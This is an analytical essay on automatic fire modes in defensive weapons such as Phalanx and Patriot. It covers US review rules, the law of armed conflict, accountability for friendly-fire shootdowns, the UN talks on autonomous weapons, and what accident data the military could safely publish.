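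The memo's interim approvals might help. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials can let units use a system conditionally while the longer-term paperwork continues. They could approve the semi-automatic mode first and wait for better evidence before approving the automatic mode.

### The law of armed conflict when the mode goes on

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of what a department's own policy permits. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts several of its main rules as customary law. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so its rules on attacks apply equally to defensive weapons.

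These rules mainly protect civilians, not a force from its own mistakes, so shooting down the Tornado and the F-18 did not break the rule of distinction. If Patriot had shot down two airliners through the same errors, the questions in the table would have been legal questions.

| Rule | When someone activates the mode | While the mode is on |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: direct attacks only at military targets | Will the criteria separate those targets from the civilian traffic likely to appear? | Has the traffic changed? |
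| Proportionality: don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage | Where will debris and stray rounds fall? | Has the weapon moved closer to civilians? |
| Precautions: do what is feasible to verify targets and limit harm | Would a narrower setting, or fewer hours, still protect the force? | Is there time to check this track? |
| Duty to cancel or suspend an attack | Can someone stop the weapon? | Is it now apparent that the target is wrong or the harm excessive? |
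| Weapons review | Does this use fit what the lawyers reviewed? | Has a modification made a new review necessary? |

Distinction is easy with an anti-ship missile, which is itself a military object, but much harder with aircraft. Under weapons free, an airliner is at risk because it carries no military IFF to identify it as friendly. If civil flights share the airspace, combining weapons free with an automatic mode is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, unless the system can reliably recognise airliners some other way.

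Proportionality concerns the harm that an attack on a lawful target would do to civilians. Far out at sea, a burst from Phalanx may endanger nobody except the crew of the ship the missile is aimed at, but in port the same burst could send hundreds of rounds over a town. A captain who left the gun in automatic mode at sea has to reconsider the setting before entering harbour, even if the threat hasn't changed.

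What counts as a single attack is debatable. If each engagement is a separate attack, nobody may be making the legal judgement when it is due, because the machine fires by itself. If the whole period in automatic mode is one attack, a captain's single judgement on Monday could cover every shot until Friday. Neither answer is satisfactory. The law's duties fall on people, so the person who activates the mode must be able to foresee reasonably well what it will fire at. This limits how broad the targeting criteria can be and how long the mode can stay on. A new flight schedule or a change of position would call for a new decision.

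Precautions therefore consist largely of limiting when and where the automatic mode is on. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 airliners a day pass within reach of a battery and that the system would wrongly fire at one in a million. Over 100 days of continuous automatic operation, the chance that it would fire at an airliner is about 1 in 50 (200 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.02). If the mode is on for only one hour a day and the flights are spread evenly, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,200. A commander who could have limited the hours without weakening the defence would find it hard to claim that they had taken all feasible precautions.

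For operations at sea or in the air, Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" instead of "all feasible precautions". The difference rarely matters for activation. For example, checking the civil flight schedule before turning on automatic mode is both feasible and reasonable.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. When the veto window is six seconds, this will seldom become apparent in time. The duty has more effect before the system declares a target. If the crew learns that an airliner has left its route and is heading their way, they should switch off the automatic mode for aircraft at that point. A crew can't avoid the duty by not watching, because the treaty also requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

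A weapons review determines whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Under Directive 3000.09, US lawyers also review modifications. They can establish that Phalanx is lawful against missiles at sea, but they can't decide in advance whether it should be in automatic mode at a particular place and time. Doctrine statements complicate the review because a crew can use them to change what Aegis will fire at without modifying the software. The review has to cover the range of rules that crews may write, and the captain who approves the rules has to stay within that range.

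### Who answers for a wrongful engagement

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including what their weapons do in automatic mode. It can pay compensation even if no one committed a crime. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down and agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or, according to some courts, recklessness, and an operator who honestly believes that a missile is coming has neither. Commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and did nothing. This rule is hard to apply when a machine responds to a false track, because the machine isn't a subordinate and hasn't committed a crime.

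People can still be responsible for what a weapon does in automatic mode. A commander who activates the mode knowing that it misidentifies civil aircraft may be reckless, and might face prosecution if it shoots one down. Military discipline covers more conduct than criminal law does, and it ended careers after the attack on the Stark. Engineers and procurement officials may have made the decisive mistake years earlier, but connecting them with a particular death is usually much harder.

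Blame should roughly follow how much time and information each person had. An operator with six seconds to decide and a screen showing a missile had little of either. The officer who turned the mode on had longer to think, and those who fielded the system despite knowing about a fault had the longest. An inquiry that starts with the operator will tend to put the most blame on the person who had the least time and information.

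### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also called for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

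A ship's gun on automatic against missiles in the open sea comes close to meeting these recommendations. Missiles are military objects by nature, few civilians are nearby, and the crew can switch the gun off. The crew may not have time to intervene against fast missiles, so the other limits have to make up for that. Automatic fire against crewed boats falls much further short of the recommendations. A naval attack craft is military by nature, but a fishing boat packed with explosives is military only because of how someone is using it, which radar can't detect.

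Governments that want to regulate autonomous weapons often leave existing defences out of the debate. In a paper for the UN talks in 2017, the Netherlands defined an autonomous weapon partly by humans' inability to stop the attack once it has started. A gun with a working off switch falls outside that definition. In 2016, France similarly described lethal autonomous weapons as having no human supervision at all and excluded existing automatic systems.

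The United States includes supervised systems in its definition of autonomous weapons but opposes a ban. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting can strike military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 30 countries have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Whether a ban would cover a ship's gun depends on which definition they adopt.

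The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and in a formal group of experts since 2017. The group works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026.

In 2025 the group was still negotiating a draft text that described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That wording would cover Phalanx in automatic mode even though an operator can stop it, whereas the Dutch definition would not. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and for limits on targets, duration and area. "Context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate"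 in the American directive.

The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's account dates from March and *Just Security*'s from July, so neither covers the outcome.

### Is the exemption too easy?

The case for exempting local defence weapons from senior review is mostly practical. Ships have used guns for local defence for decades, their main targets are easy to recognise, and senior approval would add little to the testing and legal review that the weapons still go through.

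The argument against it, which Bode and Watts also raise as a worry, is that governments that accept an off switch as adequate control for a ship's gun may also accept it for weapons that find and attack vehicles in a town. The Dutch and French definitions make that easier because they exclude from the discussion any weapon that a human can stop, however little time the human has to do so.

A gun that fires at missiles over the open sea is fairly safe for civilians mainly because its target is distinctive and its surroundings are empty, and less because an operator can switch it off. It would still be fairly safe if the operator had two seconds to veto firing instead of six, but it would be far less safe over a busy airport, even if the operator had a full minute. The gun is therefore a poor precedent for any weapon that lacks those conditions.

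Patriot in 2003 is the hardest case for defenders of the exemption. The directive didn't exist yet, but the battery that shot down the F-18 would probably have qualified, because operators were supervising it and it was defending ground troops against ballistic missiles, which are materiel targets in a time-critical attack. The exemption applies regardless of how many friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area.

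In a senior review, officials might have asked about Patriot's misclassification of aircraft, which had sometimes occurred in tests. The review requires them to verify, for instance, that the weapon's targeting logic and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". But they might also have expected a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly flights, as the developers did, and approved the weapon.

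The directive is even weaker on later changes. If a weapon has passed the senior review, a substantial change to its intended targets requires a new review. But an exempt weapon can be reassigned from targeting missiles to targeting drones, which are much harder to tell apart, without any senior review, as long as the new use still fits the exemption.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would help with networked defences, where a computer many kilometres from the gun may mislabel an object. But it would also bring much ordinary command software under weapons rules, so the definition would have to be narrow.

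A more modest change would keep the exemption for missiles, rockets and shells but require a senior review before an automatic mode may engage aircraft, boats or drones. The review would add delay, which Hegseth's memo is meant to reduce. If the requirement applied only to the automatic mode, units could use the weapon in semi-automatic mode during the review. They would still be exposed to a large drone attack, so the Deputy Secretary's waiver would have to remain available.

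## What the public cannot find out

Armed forces mostly keep to themselves how often automatic modes against aircraft pick the wrong target, how often an operator stops them in time, and other facts needed to judge whether a senior review of these modes is worth the delay. The table groups the main unknowns by the question they leave open. Its last column is partly guesswork, because the services seldom publish who keeps which records.

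| Question | Best public evidence | What is missing | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mode is normal in which situation? | Captain Galluch on Aegis; Hawley and the Army's 1987 manual on Patriot | Current standing orders, by threat and region | Fleet and theatre commands, ships, batteries |
| Who holds engagement authority in a given operation? | General US doctrine; accounts of Iraq in 2003 | The present delegation | The joint force commander and the air defence commander |
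| How long do automatic modes stay on? | The Defense Science Board on Patriot's "largely automatic" operation in Iraq | Hours in each mode | Ships and batteries, if their logs record the mode |
| Which criteria trigger fire? | Broad descriptions, such as the British findings on the Tornado | The actual values and rules | The armed services and the manufacturers |
| How often do operators veto? | Single cases and laboratory experiments | The number of vetoes, and of targets declared | Perhaps nobody |
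| How many false engagements and near misses occur? | Investigations of accidents | False tracks and near misses that ended without a loss | Units, programme offices, investigators |
| How do systems perform in tests? | Yearly summaries from the Pentagon's test office; makers' claims | Error rates in realistic air traffic | The test office, programme offices, manufacturers |

Some of these numbers may not exist. An operator who switches off the automatic mode because a helicopter is about to take off may have prevented an accident, but there is no event to log. Even the Defense Science Board, whose task force heard from the military's own investigators, wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" in the shoot-downs of 2003. Declassifying files would not fill these gaps, because somebody has to decide beforehand what the system and its crew should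 record.

### The Patriot report

The full report of the Patriot task force is classified. The public has a summary with about three pages of text and a list of the briefings that the task force heard between August 2003 and April 2004.

The list of briefings indicates who knows what. An Army official described the data available for judging Patriot's performance against Iraqi missiles and in the friendly-fire incidents. A consultant to the Army went through "Patriot Volleys 2-15", so someone had apparently reconstructed the firings one by one. The Army's inspector general, the Air Force's investigators, Central Command, Raytheon and the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy, also gave briefings. In March 2004 the task force heard an additional assessment of the F-18's loss. Several organisations probably hold evidence about whether that shot followed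 an order to fire or an order to ready the launchers, but outsiders still can't settle the question.

When a report is secret, the public cannot check what interested parties say about it. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews in 2005 that the task force had validated that Patriot "performed as designed", and declined to comment further. In the public summary, the task force wrote that the Patriot battalions operated reliably, but also that Patriot's design was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. A system can work as designed and still be unsuited to the war in which it is used. Only someone with the classified text can tell whether the task force reached the conclusion the spokesman described.

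### The targeting doctrine of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. The revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not announce it and has not released it. The latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text and reported on it in late June.

According to Bloomberg News, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law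 of war. It says AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the document doesn't provide any.

A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The chapter and the reply don't necessarily contradict each other, since one concerns the future and the other the present. The reply is harder to reconcile with the defensive weapons that US forces already have. For a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, the reply is true only if the gun's rule-based software doesn't count as AI and switching the mode on counts as the critical decision. Both interpretations are defensible, but anyone who takes "always in the loop" to mean that a person approves every shot will be wrong.

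The doctrine may also have little to do with air defence, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff cover in a separate manual. Still, apart from the word "AI", the phrase "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" fairly describes what ships' guns have been able to do for more than 40 years. If the drafters present it as a future step, they have presumably left those guns out. Outsiders would need the text to check, and they may eventually get it, because some earlier editions became public through Freedom of Information Act requests.

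### What an accident count hides

Outsiders learn most about automatic modes from accidents, because a destroyed aircraft leads to an investigation. But the number of accidents reveals very little about how well people supervise these weapons. On average,

friendly aircraft hit = mistaken declarations × (1 − share vetoed) × share of shots that hit

The table shows how many mistaken declarations there could have been if two friendly aircraft were lost and every mistaken shot hit.

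| Share of mistaken declarations that operators veto | Mistaken declarations | Shots that operators stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 |
| 99% | 200 | 198 |

The public cannot tell how often operators veto the machine's decisions. If they never do, the machine is rarely wrong and the supervisors add nothing to its safety, but if they veto 99% of its decisions, it is almost always wrong and only the supervisors keep it safe. A commander should draw very different conclusions from these two cases, for instance about whether it matters if a faster missile leaves operators less time to veto.

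Near misses mostly become public by accident. USS Gettysburg destroyed an aircraft with a missile in 2024, which brought to light a second missile that it fired and, as Business Insider reported, a third jet that it targeted without firing. It can also be unclear what kind of event a near miss was. SpaceNews described the F-16 incident of March 2003 as a close call in which a Patriot battery locked on to the jet, while the Defense Science Board listed it as a US aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. If the pilot had flown on without firing, the incident might not have appeared on any list.

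Successes are nearly as hard to count. When Central Command announced that USS Gravely had shot down a missile, it didn't mention the gun or its mode. Anyone who relies on reported accidents will therefore probably judge automatic modes too harshly. Relying on sales brochures will have the opposite effect, since, as Bode and Watts point out, manufacturers and defence ministries are unlikely to publish their failed tests.

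Without data, experts argue from judgement. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief weapons tester, told SpaceNews that Patriot's operators could probably have more say in firing without adding much time. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. Much of this disagreement is about how many seconds an operator adds, which the Army could measure in a simulator.

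### Kuwait, March 2026

The loss of three American F-15E fighters early in the war with Iran shows how little outsiders may learn even about very recent cases. The jets went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March, US time, and all six crew members ejected and survived. Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake and promised more information, according to Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*.

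The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles at the American jets, according to Newsbomb's *WSJ*, a Greek account of the story. The Journal's three sources knew the investigation's early findings, but Reuters could not verify the claim. A repeat of 2003 had been a natural suspicion, because Kuwait has Patriot batteries. If the Journal's report is right, the case concerns how pilots identify other aircraft and has no bearing on automatic modes. In that case, anyone who listed it as a Patriot failure in the first week was wrong.

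In the same month an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait. An Army investigation found that the drone had evaded US defences, according to an official who spoke anonymously nine months later, on 1 December (MPR News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses*, 2026). "Evaded" could mean that no sensor noticed the drone, that a crew saw it and held fire, or that a weapon fired and missed. An automatic mode could have made a difference only in the second case, so the finding is not evidence for or against using such modes more often.

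### Russia, China, Israel and Europe

Most of the detailed evidence on automatic modes is American, and much of it is old. The fullest public description of Patriot's settings dates from 1987, and the best-documented automatic engagement of a friendly aircraft happened in 2003. The evidence is mostly American partly because the United States, to its credit, investigates its accidents and publishes some of the results. Because it discloses more than any other country, most of the known examples of failure are also American.

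Bode and Watts tried to look more widely. American and Russian weapons make up 12 of their 28 systems, and most of the others are European, Israeli, Indian, Chinese or South Korean. They had to rely on brochures, official fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press, and they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. Their catalogue includes the following:

- **Russia.** The Kashtan-M and Pantsir-S1 short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The longer-range S-400 reportedly takes 9 to 10 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts left out the A-135, which defends against ballistic missiles, because open information about its automation was negligible.
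- **China.** The catalogue covers the HQ-9 missile system and the Type 730 ship's gun. Vague descriptions of automation are a problem for many countries' systems, but often worst for Chinese ones.
- **Israel.** The Arrow missile defence system can run in automatic mode in certain circumstances.
- **Europe.** The French Crotale, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the British Rapier also reportedly respond in about six seconds. The manufacturer MBDA advertises SAMP/T, a French-Italian system, as "highly automated".

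The response time is how quickly a system in automatic mode can engage a target after detecting it. Any veto has to come within that time, so these figures suggest that supervisors of the faster systems have as little chance to intervene as a Phalanx crew facing a fast missile. But the figures describe the equipment at its fastest, and they don't show how often Russian or French crews let it operate that fast.

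The word "autonomous" can mislead, because it sometimes means only that a battery can work without the rest of its network. Public data can also disappear. The researcher Heather Roff coded the autonomous functions of 284 weapons from five exporting countries, but her dataset is no longer available on Arizona State University's website.

Governments outside the United States sometimes answer direct questions. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament, in a written answer on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, that a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons in British operations. He said Phalanx was an exception to the practice of having a human acquire the target, but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release" there too. Bode and Watts also quote a British doctrine publication according to which Phalanx has an automatic mode with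 "very limited parameters". The two statements are consistent if "authorise" includes switching that mode on. If it means approving each shot, British crews didn't use the automatic mode at all. A further question in Parliament could have established which meaning was intended.

### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reason to hide some of this information. An attacker who knows which criteria a system applies, or when it is in automatic mode, can plan around them, and the defenders can't quickly rewrite their software. Facts that look harmless separately can also be revealing together. For example, a single ship's hours in automatic mode, compared with its movements, might show how its captain reacts to warnings. Secrecy also means that an enemy who doesn't know which mode a gun is in must plan for its fastest response.

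The argument for secrecy is strongest for the criteria, which outsiders hardly need. To judge whether people control a weapon, it is enough to know that someone has tested the criteria against realistic civil traffic and how often they failed. The argument also applies to the mode and the engagement authority in an ongoing operation, but it gets weaker once the operation is over and the force has changed its software and procedures.

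Whether publishing test results would help an enemy depends on the test. Anyone who owns a particular missile could use the rate at which a defence misses it, but how often the defence mistakes airliners for missiles matters mainly to people who fly. The number of vetoes in a year would be of almost no use to an attacker. The Pentagon chose not to classify the targeting doctrine, so the danger of helping an enemy is a weak reason for withholding the whole text.

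Another argument for secrecy is that sailors may stop reporting their mistakes if they expect to read about them in the newspaper, and then even the navy won't know how many near misses it has. This is a serious objection to publishing individual reports, but a yearly total would not expose anyone.

Secrecy also harms the military. Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and the people who knew about it did not get it fixed. Pressure from Congress or pilots' families might have helped, but they could not press for a repair without knowing about the fault.

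### What could be published safely

The Navy has already disclosed more sensitive information than a count of automatic engagements. In December 2025, about a year after the Gettysburg incident, it released a 152-page investigation and three others from the same deployment, Marine Corps Times reported. The public learned that the cruiser's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks. A naval officer told reporters, including The War Zone, that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on the cruiser. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

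All four released reports were heavily redacted, the one on Gettysburg most of all, according to Breaking Defense. The Navy removed the names of those responsible and any punishments. One officer defended this by saying, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." He is right that readers don't need the names to understand automatic modes. An accident report is useful if it gives the mode, when the system or crew declared the target, and what each person who could have stopped the shot knew at that moment. Censors could leave those details in without revealing the criteria.

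The Marine Corps disclosed more about an artillery accident in October 2025, when a shell exploded early over a California highway during an anniversary event and fragments hit two police vehicles. According to AP (2026), the Corps released a 666-page report in which investigators gave the tolerance for a defect as one in a million and admitted that they had no definitive explanation.

Publishing that rate allowed outsiders to test it. The organisers had planned to fire 60 rounds, so the chance of such a defect at the event was 60 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1 in 17,000. Odds that low are a reason to ask what was unusual that day, even though armies fire so many shells that one will eventually fail somewhere. KPBS's *'One in a million' defect led to October I-5 artillery explosion* (2026) explains that the investigators suspected the six howitzers stood so close together that electromagnetic interference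 upset the fuze, but could not test this. For an automatic mode, the corresponding figure would be the share of friendly aircraft that the system wrongly declares hostile.

The artillery case is in some respects an easy precedent, because the accident happened at home in peacetime and 28 members of Congress had demanded answers. But official auditors have also reported weaknesses in ship defences without an accident to prompt them, as GAO did in 2000, and the Pentagon's test office reports on individual systems every year.

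Automatic engagements would have to be defined before they could be counted. Just Security complained in July that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a navy that chooses its own definition can make the number as small as it likes. It would be better to record two facts for each shot: the mode when it was fired and the last human act before it. The 2003 F-18 shootdown would then be recorded as an engagement in automatic mode that, on Hawley's account, followed an order to ready the launchers. The Navy has already let the captain of USS Carney tell reporters about 51 engagements in one deployment. Publishing a total for the whole fleet, split by mode and delayed by a year, would add little that an enemy could use.

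To judge a weapon's safety from an accident-free record, the public would need to know how many hours it had spent in automatic mode. If the chance of a mistaken shot is p in every hour, and the hours are independent, the probability of no mistaken shots in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a clean record makes higher rates unlikely. After 300 clean hours, the true rate could still plausibly be one mistake in 100 hours, but after 30,000 it is unlikely to be worse than one in 10,000.

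A system's hours of operation over empty sea do not show what it would do near an airport, so the figures would have to distinguish at least between crowded and empty airspace. But a finer breakdown would reveal more about where the ships were and what they were doing. A cautious navy would probably publish no more than two broad categories for the whole fleet.

Publishing review decisions would carry the least risk. The Pentagon could report each year how many autonomous weapons passed the senior review, how many it refused, how many received a waiver, and which ones it exempted as local defence. It already has to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. If it also published the broad type of target, such as missiles, aircraft, boats or drones, Congress and the public could notice when a gun exempted for use against missiles starts to fire automatically at something harder to identify.
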